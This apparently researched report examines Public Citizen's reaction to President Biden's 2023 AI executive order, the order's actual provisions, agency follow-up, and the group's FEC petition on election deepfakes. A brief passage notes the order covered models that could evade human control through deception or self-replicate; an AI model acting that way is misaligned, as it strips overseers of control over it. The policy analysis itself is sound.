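# Public Citizen's reaction to President Biden's executive order on AI (Executive Order 14110) and to its revocation

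## Public Citizen, the order and the months before it

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", a long set of instructions to US federal agencies about AI. Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, responded the same day with a press release, *Biden's New Executive Order Is a Commendable First Step In Regulating AI* (the October 2023 statement). In it, the group's president, Robert Weissman, called the order "a vital step" and "only a first step". President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

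Public Citizen is a national nonprofit that campaigns for consumer protection and corporate accountability. Ralph Nader founded it in 1971. It reported more than 500,000 members and supporters in *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections* (2025), a statement for a Senate subcommittee. Weissman was its president in 2023 and co-president by 2025. The group does no technical AI research and writes little about how models work internally. It treats a chatbot much as it would a car or a drug, as a product that a company should test before selling and take responsibility for afterwards.

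### Orders, regulations and laws

Calling the order a first step makes sense only in light of the next steps Weissman wanted, agency regulation and legislation. The federal government can act on AI through executive orders, regulations and legislation, which differ considerably in force.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies, issued without a vote in Congress. It binds those agencies, but it can impose requirements on private companies only where Congress has already given the president or an agency some power over them. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defense, to require reports from AI developers. A later president can revoke an order with a signature, even on the first day in office.

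Agencies make regulations, again under powers that come from Congress. An agency normally publishes a proposal, takes comments from the public, responds to them and issues a final rule, which binds companies directly. To repeal the rule, the agency usually has to go through the same procedure again and give reasons that will stand up in court. Judges can also strike a rule down, and Congress can override it.

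A law needs a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber if the president vetoes it. It can create new duties and powers, and it can displace state law on the same subject (preemption). A president can't revoke it alone. Undoing it takes another law or a court ruling that it is unconstitutional, though an unwilling administration can enforce it weakly.

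So an order is the quickest of the three to make and the easiest to undo. Supporters of an AI order knew this well before Trump revoked Biden's. In the spring of 2023, the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, was urging Biden to issue one, and Axios' *Progressives press Biden to issue an AI executive order* noted that lasting rules would require Congress.

### The order in outline

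The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It opens with eight principles, which cover safety, competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and American leadership abroad. Most of the rest assigns tasks to agencies and cabinet secretaries, with deadlines that are often 90, 180 or 270 days away. A task may be to write a report, issue guidance for others or take the first step toward a regulation. Little changed for people outside government on the day of the signing, because the order's effect depended on documents that officials had yet to write.

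In the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2023), Biden described the order as the most significant action any government had taken on AI safety, security and trust. He grouped its aims into five areas: the security of powerful systems, public trust in what people see and hear, privacy and civil rights, the interests of consumers and workers, and American leadership in innovation. But he said "we still need Congress to act" and asked for legislation to stop technology companies from collecting children's data online and to limit what they collect on everyone else.

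Weissman was repeating, more sharply, Biden's own point at the signing that Congress needed to act. The October 2023 statement praised five features of the order, and its phrase "only a first step" was hardly a rebuke, since Biden was also asking Congress for legislation.

### From the Blueprint to a moratorium

Weissman wrote that the order built on two earlier moves by the administration. The first was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022. Its five principles are that automated systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, and should respect privacy, and that people should know when such a system is making a decision about them and should be able to reach a human instead. The Blueprint is not legally binding.

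On 4 May 2023, the heads of Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI met Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, the administration that day announced $140 million for new AI research institutes and a promise from leading developers to submit their systems to a public evaluation. In Public Citizen's *White House Action to Rein In AI a Good First Step*, Weissman called the announcement "a useful step forward, but much more is needed". Public Citizen admired the Blueprint, and Weissman welcomed its use as a standard for judging the companies and asked for legislation to make its principles enforceable.

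Weissman then went further, arguing that companies and their top developers knew the risks of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound), but that each company believed it could not slow down while its rivals kept going. "Big Tech companies need to be saved from themselves," he said. This is a collective-action argument. If every firm expects to lose its market by pausing alone, only a rule that binds them all will produce a pause, however good any one firm's intentions are. Weissman therefore wanted Biden to call for, and Congress to pass, a moratorium on deploying new generative AI until a "robust regulatory framework" existed. In April, the group had already argued for a pause.

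Weissman's proposed moratorium differed from the pause requested in the open letter of March 2023, in which technology leaders and researchers asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. His moratorium would have applied to releasing products, and Congress would have imposed it instead of relying on the laboratories to agree. It also had no fixed end. He did not say what would count as a robust framework, or whether a new version of an existing chatbot was a "new" technology, and a bill would have had to settle both. The October 2023 statement does not repeat the demand for a moratorium.

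### Promises from the companies

On 21 July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to security testing, partly by independent experts, and to ways of reporting vulnerabilities. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* reported that the companies also promised digital watermarks to help people recognize AI-generated images, and public reports on flaws and risks. Common Dreams (2023) reported that campaigners applauded the commitments and also asked lawmakers and regulators for enforceable rules.

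Weissman's October 2023 statement omits these commitments from its list of what the order builds on. Public Citizen considered such promises insufficient, judging by its other publications. In September 2023 it wrote that industry "cannot be left to regulate itself". When 20 technology companies pledged in February 2024 to fight deceptive AI content in that year's elections, the group's executive vice president, Lisa Gilbert, responded much as Weissman had in May. She said in Public Citizen's *Tech Accord Will Help Protect Elections from AI* that she was happy to see the companies act, but that self-policing was "not enough".

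Later evidence gives this skepticism some support. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies, the original seven and others that joined later, on how far their public disclosures showed them keeping the commitments. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was 52%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protects its weights well but doesn't disclose how would also score badly. But outsiders can't check whether such a company is keeping its promise, which is close to what Public Citizen was complaining about.

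### The September report on human-like AI

Public Citizen made its most detailed demands before the order in *Chatbots Are Not People*, by its research director Rick Claypool, published on 26 September 2023. Claypool wrote about "counterfeit people", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase for AI systems that pass as human or invite users to treat them as human. People readily imagine a mind behind fluent conversation, as the MIT professor Joseph Weizenbaum saw in the 1960s with Eliza, a very simple chatbot. Claypool argued that companies now exploit this tendency on purpose, because a user who likes and trusts a chatbot stays longer and buys more.

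Claypool did not accept that the technology makes human-like behavior unavoidable. Companies already pay contractors to reduce abusive and biased output, and they could pay to reduce human-like behavior too. *Human-Like A.I. Is Deceptive and Dangerous*, the Public Citizen press release that accompanied the report, gives the example of a chatbot calling itself "this model" instead of "I". Claypool also did not think disclosure would be enough. A 2019 California law requires bots in sales and political campaigns to identify themselves, but people who know they are talking to a machine can still become attached to it.

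The evidence for all this is uneven. Much of it comes from press reports of single cases, such as a Belgian father of two who killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. These cases show that harm can happen but are little evidence of how often it does. An experiment on essay writing provides stronger evidence. People who wrote about social media with the help of a deliberately biased model were twice as likely to argue for the position it favored, and their opinions afterwards tended to match that position. The evidence from a study of the mental health app Wysa is mixed. A co-author said that users often perceived the chatbot as human, but only 7% of the 1,205 participants sent messages that personified it.

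Public Citizen recommended ten policies. It wanted to ban counterfeit humans from commercial transactions, to stop human-like AI from targeting anyone under 18 or collecting their data, and to forbid systems from exploiting conditions such as grief or depression to hold a user's attention. It also wanted restrictions on human-like avatars, first-person pronouns and displays of emotion, and repeated reminders that the user was dealing with a machine. Operators of widely used chatbots would have to report how much time people spent on them and keep personal data secure. Systems that simulate social relationships would have to pass safety tests before release. Health-related tools would need approval from the Food and Drug Administration before sale, either as Class III devices, the agency's strictest category, or under a new, tougher procedure. Companies that deceived people with counterfeit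 humans could face penalties up to a total ban on developing and deploying AI.

A president could order very little of what these ten policies called for, because nearly all of them would impose duties on private companies. That takes a law or a regulation authorized by one, and the existing laws had gaps. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, had warned firms against manipulative chatbot design, but as Claypool pointed out, it had also acknowledged that many of the concerns fell outside its authority. Anyone who wanted the ten policies was therefore bound to find even a good executive order insufficient.

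### The trade decision

The other move that Weissman credited was a trade decision in the week before the signing, with little apparent connection to AI. The United States was taking part in talks on electronic commerce among some 90 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2019 it had proposed rules there that would guarantee the free flow of data across borders and, as Digital Watch's *US withdraws digital trade demands in WTO talks* explains, would bar countries from requiring reviews of software source code. In a statement dated 24 October 2023, the Office of the US Trade Representative, USTR (2023), announced that the country no longer supported proposals that might "prejudice or hinder" its own debates about data and source code.

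Public Citizen had feared that such rules would constrain legislators. A country that breaks a trade agreement can face a formal complaint and retaliation from the other governments that signed it. Suppose the United States had promised never to require access to source code, and Congress then wanted inspectors to examine the software behind an AI system that screens job applicants. Opponents of the bill could have argued, perhaps correctly, that it violated a treaty obligation. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-expression organization, published a letter three months later in which civil society groups similarly warned that the rules proposed in the talks could make it very difficult for authorities to protect consumers from bias and discrimination by AI systems.

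Melinda St. Louis, who directed the group's trade program, said in Public Citizen's *U.S. Decision on WTO E-Commerce Talks Today Is a Welcome Step* that the decision brought trade policy into line with the AI Bill of Rights. She congratulated the trade representative, Katherine Tai, on refusing to settle in a trade pact questions that legislators and regulators were still debating. Weissman made the same point more briefly in the October 2023 statement, saying the administration had ensured that its trade policy "does not preempt AI and technology-related policymaking". He used "preempt" loosely, to mean blocking domestic rules in advance through an international commitment.

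St. Louis also called the decision "a stinging rebuke to Big Tech", which is probably an overstatement. USTR had withdrawn its support for certain proposals so that debate at home could continue, but it had not opposed free data flows, and it stayed in the talks. The reversal also looked untidy. CSIS, a Washington think tank, remarked in its commentary *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows* that it was unusual for a lower-level official in Geneva to carry out a complete turnaround in negotiating aims. On 29 October, the day before Biden signed the order, the United States joined the other G7 trade ministers in Japan in a declaration that supported open digital markets and opposed "digital protectionism".

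## What the October 2023 statement praised, compared with the order's text

Weissman responded quickly, calling the order "a vital step" but "only a first step". Biden spoke at the signing at about 2:50 p.m., according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), and Common Dreams quoted Weissman in its coverage the same day. Weissman wrote that the order "appears to be both sweeping and specific" and that Public Citizen would "need to review the details".

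The White House published a fact sheet that day, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its wording is in places stronger than the order's. It also describes Biden's actions as "vital steps forward", which is close to Weissman's verdict.

Weissman listed five features that particularly pleased the group, then added a sixth, the government's power as a buyer. The list of five has fewer than fifty words, so its meaning depends heavily on nouns such as "requirements" and "duties". *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts 150 requirements in the order, all of them for federal bodies. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, likewise classifies the order as applying mainly to the government.

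### Algorithmic racism

"Protection against algorithmic racism" is Weissman's own phrase. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) uses the term "algorithmic discrimination" rather than "racism", and mentions race only in the title of an earlier order on racial equity. The paraphrase is still fair, because an automated system discriminates when it treats people worse because of race, sex, disability or another legally protected characteristic, even unintentionally. For example, a tenant-screening program that relies on eviction and criminal records may reject Black applicants at a higher rate even without data on race. The National Consumer Law Center, NCLC (2023), also welcomed the order the next day as a first safeguard against wider racial disparities in housing, lending and credit.

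The main tasks in the civil rights section all fell due within a year:

| Who | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | Convene the heads of federal civil rights offices to discuss using their powers against algorithmic discrimination | 28 January 2024 |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Publish a plan for automated systems in state and local benefit programs, covering unjust denials and appeals to a human | 27 April 2024 |
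| Department of Agriculture | Issue similar guidance for the benefit programs it administers | 27 April 2024 |
| Department of Housing and Urban Development | Issue guidance on tenant screening and housing advertisements | 27 April 2024 |
| Department of Labor | Publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring | 29 October 2024 |
| Department of Justice | Report to the president on AI in criminal justice, from sentencing to predictive policing | 29 October 2024 |

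None of this gave a landlord, lender or employer a new legal duty. Guidance can still matter, because the Fair Housing Act already forbids racial discrimination in renting. A landlord who learns that the housing department applies the act to screening software has a reason to check the software. Biden only encouraged the heads of the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which have direct power over lenders, to consider requiring the firms they regulate to examine their lending models for bias.

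Biden set firmer requirements for the government itself. His order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, 150 days to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. Where appropriate, agencies would have to assess and reduce discrimination, tell people that AI was in use and offer human review of adverse decisions.

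Caitlin Seeley George of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, whom Common Dreams quoted alongside Weissman, saw a "gaping hole" in the order's treatment of police use of AI. She named predictive policing, pre-trial risk scores and facial recognition among the most harmful uses. The order's text largely supports her criticism. It required the Justice Department to write a report and recommend best practices, but set no limits on how local police could use AI. It also told agencies to prevent discrimination in federal programs, but exempted their civil and criminal enforcement work.

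The civil rights requirements were also less likely to have deadlines. Stanford HAI found fixed dates for 64% of them, compared with 90% of the safety requirements. This difference probably matters, because the institute's research on earlier AI orders found that outsiders could confirm that a task was completed considerably more often when it had a deadline.

### Labels on AI-generated content

The biggest gap between Weissman's praise and the order's text concerned labeling. He welcomed "requirements for AI-generated content to be properly labeled", but the order does not require companies to label such content.

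Biden instead asked for a report and two sets of guidance. The Secretary of Commerce had 240 days to report on methods for tracing where content came from, labeling it and detecting it. One method is watermarking, which embeds hard-to-remove information in AI output. The secretary then had 180 days to issue guidance on the available tools, and OMB had a further 180 days to advise agencies on labeling and authenticating the content they publish. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, calculated that OMB's advice would be due on 21 June 2025. Trump revoked the order five months before that date.

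The law firm Locke Lord (2023) wrote that the order stopped short of a watermarking mandate. Another firm, Jenner, compared the planned labeling of government content with 15 technology companies' nonbinding promises about their own products. Accounts differed on whether agencies had to watermark AI content. Good Morning America reported that the White House would require it, while Manatt's *Takeaways From the Biden Administration's Executive Order on AI* described the order as only encouraging it. The order leaves most of this to OMB, whose general guidance on government AI was to include recommendations on "reasonable steps to watermark or otherwise label" generated output.

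Biden had a technical reason to hold back on watermarking, which was immature, especially for text. A signal hidden in the choice of words may not survive if someone rewords the paragraph. Stanford HAI's *Decoding the White House AI Executive Order's Achievements* warned that lawmakers who mandated watermarking too early might demand something infeasible, and it therefore described the Commerce report as vital. But in *White House AI Executive Order Takes On Complexity of Content Integrity Issues*, DiResta and Willner thought Biden relied too heavily on technical solutions to this problem.

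### Testing products and reporting tests

Weissman also praised "affirmative duties on companies to test the safety of their products". An affirmative duty is an obligation to do something, such as a drug company's obligation to run trials before selling a drug. Biden's order created a duty to report rather than a duty to test.

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start using the Defense Production Act to require information from companies that were developing the most capable models or intended to. The companies would have to disclose their training plans, who held the model weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from theft or tampering. They would also have to report the results of red-team testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm, and what they had done to reduce the dangers.

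The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had 270 days to write guidelines for red-team testing. Until then, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had run no such tests had no results to report. Biden also set no pass mark and gave no official the power to stop a release.

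The order calls for reports "on an ongoing basis" and does not tie them to a release date. Locke Lord and Scientific American, however, both wrote that companies would have to share information before releasing a model to the public.

Scientific American's description of the rule as a first, limited step toward mandated transparency is more accurate than Weissman's, because a company could have declined to test without breaking any duty. In Weissman's defense, a reporting duty can pressure companies to test. A developer that tells the Commerce Department it has tested nothing invites awkward questions, and once NIST had published its guidelines, the department could have written its rule on the expectation that developers would have results to report.

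The order came closer to mandatory safety standards in its passage on critical infrastructure, which Weissman didn't single out. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to work NIST's existing AI risk management framework into safety guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators. Within 240 days after that, White House officials were to coordinate agencies' steps to make all or part of the guidelines mandatory. Such rules would have bound a power company that used AI, but not the developer of a consumer chatbot. For medical tools, the health department had 180 days to commission a strategy covering assessment before sale and oversight afterwards. This resembles the approval process Claypool had proposed in September, but the order called only for a plan.

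### Which models had to report

The reporting duty applied to "dual-use foundation models". Biden's order defined these as broadly trained, general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Officials can't easily judge such abilities from outside, so the order also set a provisional, measurable threshold. Until the Secretary of Commerce defined a better one, a model counted if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications.

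Engineers usually estimate the computation that training takes as

6 × parameters × training tokens

where tokens are the words and word fragments that the model learns from. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token, a multiplication and an addition, plus about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. For a model with one trillion parameters (10¹²), the estimate gives:

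- 15 trillion tokens: 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, below the line
- 20 trillion tokens: 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, above it

Training crosses the reporting threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens. Users might hardly notice a difference between the two models, yet only the developer of the second would have to report its test results. That developer could also get back under the threshold by cutting the model to 800 billion parameters, which would reduce the total to 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

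In practice, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations was set for future models. Stanford HAI cited an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, about a fifth of the threshold, and Harris and Jaikaran wrote in April 2024 that the threshold was above most models then in use. Scientific American expected the rule to apply to GPT-4's successor. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would take just under 12 days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

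The Stanford researchers questioned whether computing power was the right measure. It reflects how much a developer spent on a model, and they pointed out that a much cheaper system for discovering toxic compounds could do more harm than a large chatbot. Computing power is an even worse measure of the harms that concern a consumer group, because a companion chatbot that exploits lonely users, or a program that unfairly rejects job applicants, can run on a model far below the order's computing threshold. Claypool's September report was about products like those chatbots, and the order did not require their makers to test them or report anything.

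### Weapons and other catastrophic uses

Weissman claimed only that the order had "a focus" on "the potentially catastrophic uses of AI", and the order's text fully supports that claim. This part of the order is long and detailed, and it contains many dates.

The Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The secretary's report to the president had to include recommendations for regulating the models concerned. The Department of Energy had 270 days to develop a plan for tools to test whether models could produce such threats. The Secretary of Defense had 120 days to contract with the National Academies, which advise the government on science, for a study of AI and biological risk. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, Biden set the reporting threshold at 10²³ operations,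 a thousand times lower than the general one. The order's definition of a dual-use model also covered systems that could evade human control through deception.

Biden's most practical measure was screening orders for synthetic DNA, which companies make from sequences that customers send them. A person who used AI to design a dangerous pathogen would still need the physical material, so a supplier that checks its orders and customers may stop an attack that the AI developer's safeguards missed. The White House science office had 180 days to write a screening framework. Within another 180 days, agencies that fund life-science research were to require the researchers they funded to buy only from suppliers that followed it. The requirement would not cover laboratories without federal funding, but Biden could impose it without a new law because it was a term of the government's own grants.

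### Monopolies

Weissman said the order had "an emphasis on ensuring AI does not entrench or create monopolies". One of its opening principles is a warning about dominant firms that use their control of chips, computing power, cloud storage and data to disadvantage competitors. Biden told every agency head developing AI policy to use existing powers to promote competition, where appropriate and lawful.

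Biden was much more tentative with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces competition law. The order says that the FTC "is encouraged to consider, as it deems appropriate, whether to exercise" its existing powers, including its power to make rules. The fact sheet shortens this to encouraging the commission to exercise them. Congress set up the FTC as an independent regulatory agency, at some distance from the president, and Biden excluded such agencies from the order's definition of "agency". The order therefore urged the commission to act but gave it no task or deadline.

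The word "emphasis" fits the order's opening principle better than the measures behind it. The firm instructions were mostly about helping small companies, not restraining large ones. The Commerce Department was to open a national semiconductor research center to startups. The Small Business Administration was to set aside up to $2 million in prize money for programs that support young AI businesses. The National Science Foundation had 90 days to launch a pilot that would give researchers access to computing power and data, which few can afford on the scale of large companies. These measures may help new companies, but none would stop a dominant company from buying them. Maria Langholz of the advocacy group Demand Progress told the press that day that she expected the technology giants to go on absorbing small innovators unless there was "a major intervention".

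### The government as a buyer

Weissman's sixth point was that the government can "establish norms and standards as a major purchaser of technology", which he called "an important policy lever". A buyer can set terms without any new law. For example, an agency could refuse to buy a hiring tool unless someone independent has checked the seller's claims about bias. The seller may then find it cheaper to offer the same product to everyone than to keep a worse version for private customers. Lawyers at Manatt similarly wrote that the safeguards agencies put into vendor contracts and their other AI rules could become models for private companies.

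The order includes some provisions that support this idea. It directed OMB to issue guidance recommending that agencies apply the minimum practices for rights and safety to AI they buy, have vendors' claims independently evaluated, and oversee the systems they purchase. Within 180 days of issuing that guidance, OMB had to develop a way to ensure that contracts followed it. The council that writes the government's purchasing regulations was to consider adding the guidance on labeling, which could have made voluntary labels a condition of sale for some vendors.

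These provisions didn't cover military and intelligence systems, which Biden left to a separate memorandum. He also wanted agencies to buy more AI sooner, so he discouraged them from banning generative AI outright and gave the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing office, 180 days to make commercial AI easier to obtain. Weissman didn't mention that an agency under pressure to buy quickly may demand less from vendors.

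### Where the praise went too far

Weissman accurately described what the order says on weapons and purchasing, and somewhat overstated what it does on discrimination and competition. He was wrong about labeling and testing, where he credited Biden with imposing duties on companies. The order's text contains no such duties.

The fact sheet may explain both errors. In it, the White House promised watermarking guidance "to clearly label AI-generated content" and standards for "extensive red-team testing to ensure safety before public release". Someone with only an afternoon to respond could easily mistake the first for a labeling rule and the second for a testing rule, and Weissman had warned that his group still needed to check the details. But the errors weakened his argument for legislation, because Congress would have had less left to do if companies already had to label their output and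 test their products.

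## Why Public Citizen said the order was not enough

In Public Citizen's October 2023 statement, Weissman said the order was not enough because White House measures were "no substitute for agency regulation and legislative action". He criticized none of its specific provisions, but he wanted agencies and Congress to "take the baton from the White House and act now". It made sense to ask for both, because agencies get their powers from Congress, and Congress seldom writes the technical detail that workable rules need.

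### From an order to a law

Weissman gave a reason for acting quickly, which was that "a handful of corporations" would otherwise determine the future. He didn't explain why an order couldn't prevent this. A full argument would run roughly as follows:

1. An executive order directs agencies and creates few duties for companies.
2. It cannot give an agency new legal powers or set new penalties.
3. A later president can revoke it.
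4. Lasting duties for companies therefore require agency regulation where existing law allows it, and legislation where it does not.

Weissman gave only his conclusion, but others soon gave reasons for it. Within three months, Turner Lee and Malamud (2024) warned in *How Congress can secure Biden's AI legacy* that the order's guidelines might prove "toothless and transitory" without action by Congress, since its standards bound only federal agencies and the next administration could reverse them. Bullock (2024) explained the limit on agencies' legal powers in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*. Public Citizen said in March 2024 that the challenges of AI required "new authority" and that Congress should legislate quickly. The October 2023 statement did not mention revocation, although the next presidential election was a year away.

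Weissman distinguished a little too sharply between White House measures and agency regulation. Biden had told the Commerce Department to impose reporting duties on AI developers, which a department usually does by regulation. So the order's value depended partly on whether officials could finish such rules in time.

### Supporters and opponents of the order

Many of the order's supporters shared Weissman's view. Common Dreams quoted Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer saying that "executive orders are limited" and that AI was about the hardest subject he had tried to legislate on. Nicole Gill, who ran the advocacy group Accountable Tech, applauded Biden but argued that executive action "can only go so far". In the group's *Statement on President Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2023), she wrote that only legislation could provide comprehensive, long-term solutions.

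The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2023) also praised the order and was more specific than Weissman about the law it wanted. Its executive director, Alan Butler, argued that without a strong privacy law, nothing would meaningfully limit how companies collect and use personal data for AI. Like Weissman, EPIC credited the order with testing requirements. It cited the White House fact sheet for this, which makes it more likely that the fact sheet misled Weissman too.

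Demand Progress was more worried about market power. Langholz cited a long history of abuses by Facebook, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, in areas from cloud computing to worker surveillance, and promised to press for AI rules with "teeth" against corporate consolidation. Seeley George of Fight for the Future called the order a positive step but feared that agencies would "do the bare minimum". If they did, she said, people would keep losing homes and jobs to biased systems for another year.

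Other groups thought Biden had gone too far. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, argued that existing laws already dealt with many concerns about AI, and that "red tape" could block useful technology and help competitors such as China (Washington Times, 2023). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected voluntary guidelines to turn into a "back-door regulatory regime".

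The Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2023) complained that Biden was using the Defense Production Act as a "crutch" for his own AI priorities. It also predicted that formal safety reviews under NIST would raise costs and protect large companies, which can afford them. That prediction overstated the order about as much as Weissman's praise did, since Biden had asked NIST only for guidelines. But the alliance's director, Patrick Hedger, wanted Congress to legislate rather than wait for the president. Weissman also thought Congress should decide, though the two would probably have disagreed about most of the resulting bill.

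### What the agencies finished

OMB published draft guidance on federal AI use two days after the signing. In its comment on the draft, Public Citizen strongly supported the safeguards against bias but asked for tougher terms elsewhere. OMB had encouraged agencies to demand labeling features when they bought generative AI. Public Citizen wanted OMB to require this, and to make every agency label all content it produced wholly or partly with AI.

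The group also objected to how much discretion the new chief AI officers would have. An officer could waive the minimum practices if following them would create an "unacceptable" obstacle to vital agency functions, but the draft did not define "unacceptable". Public Citizen feared that the Department of Homeland Security might use such a waiver for facial recognition. It proposed narrower grounds for waivers, perhaps with OMB approving each one, and a ban of at least a year on AI lobbying by officers who left the government.

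Finally, Public Citizen asked for each agency to publish a list of its existing powers to regulate AI, with ideas for strengthening them. This request was directly relevant to Weissman's argument because the lists would have shown where agencies could act immediately and where only Congress could help.

OMB issued the final guidance on 28 March 2024. According to Mintz's *OMB Issues Guidance to Federal Agencies on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agencies had to appoint chief AI officers, publish inventories of their AI uses and put the minimum practices in place by 1 December 2024. In Public Citizen's *New Guidance for Government AI Use Includes Critical Protections for Civil Rights*, Richard Anthony, the group's emerging technologies policy advocate, was particularly pleased that agencies would have to consult racial and ethnic minorities and explain why they had chosen AI over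 alternatives. His response does not mention waivers, labels or the list of regulatory powers. In October 2024, OMB added guidance on buying AI. Both documents governed agencies, so they affected companies mainly as sellers to the government.

Work on labeling also imposed no duty on companies. On 20 November 2024, the standards agency NIST released *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, an overview of technical ways to show where digital content comes from. The law firm Baker McKenzie's commentary *AI tug-of-war* points out that the guidance was voluntary. It also describes more forceful action by the FTC, which used a program called Operation AI Comply to pursue businesses that deceived consumers about AI products. The FTC brought these cases under existing law, which gives NetChoice's argument some support. But Claypool had complained in September 2023 that existing law left many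 chatbot harms out of the FTC's reach.

The Commerce Department came closest to the agency regulation Weissman wanted. On 26 January 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the most capable models. In September it proposed a permanent rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, a company would have to tell the bureau whether, in the next six months, it planned to train a model or build a computing cluster above the order's thresholds. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that no longer met the thresholds would have to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports with nothing new in them.

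Bullock thought the reporting rule might be the most significant federal AI regulation yet, even though it required little more from developers than a few emails. Unlike the companies' voluntary commitments, it would carry possible civil and criminal penalties, and the bureau could ask about more than the topics listed in the rule. The libertarian Americans for Prosperity Foundation objected that the Defense Production Act was an emergency law, unsuited to this purpose. Bullock thought a legal challenge would be weak because Congress had defined "national defense" very broadly, and unlikely because the leading developers accepted mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of four times, and OpenAI wanted limits on what the bureau collected and how it used the information.

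The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, just over three months before the change of president. Biden's administration never issued a final rule, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, an explainer from the AI policy group ARI. A companion rule, open since January 2024, would have made cloud providers report foreign customers training large models, but it also remained unfinished. The delay hurt supporters of reporting because a final rule would have been based on the Defense Production Act, and Trump's officials would probably have needed a new rulemaking to repeal the rule.

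### The petition on election deepfakes

When Biden signed the order, Public Citizen had already petitioned the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, for a rule against deepfakes. Deepfakes are realistic AI-generated images, video or audio of things that never happened. The FEC is an independent agency, so Biden could not simply order it to make the rule.

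The petition relied on a provision of the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971. It bars candidates and their agents from fraudulently misrepresenting themselves as speaking, writing or acting "for or on behalf of" another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. Public Citizen wanted the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to state that the ban covers deliberately false AI content about an opponent. The proposed rule would have exempted ads that clearly disclosed their use of AI and made plain that the events were not real, according to the FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024).

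The group filed its first petition on 16 May 2023. In June the FEC split 3–3 on whether even to invite comments, one vote short of the four needed for any action. In a Public Citizen statement, Weissman called this "a shocking failure even for a notoriously feckless agency". The group filed a revised petition on 13 July. Gilbert told reporters that the FEC could act at once and "doesn't need a statute to force them to act", according to Roll Call's *Group pushing FEC on deepfake ads submitting new petition* (2023). In August the commissioners voted 6–0 to seek comments, and the FEC received more than 2,000.

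Much of the dispute concerned what it means to speak "for" a candidate. In Public Citizen's *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, Weissman argued that anyone who puts false words into a rival's mouth is fraudulently speaking "for" that rival. The Republican National Committee read the law as a ban on pretending to be another campaign. Both sides discussed AI-generated images that Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign had shared, which showed Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the former head of the national infectious disease institute. On the committee's reading, the images were lawful because DeSantis's campaign had not claimed to act for Trump's.

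The FEC's past decisions support the narrower reading. The agency's Republican chairman cited one example in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey on Notification of Disposition*. In 2000, a Republican campaign attacked its Democratic opponent in a letter on the local Democrats' letterhead. The FEC found reason to believe that this broke the law because the campaign had disguised who sent the letter. An ad that openly comes from one campaign but contains a fake video of its rival is a different kind of deception, closer to defamation.

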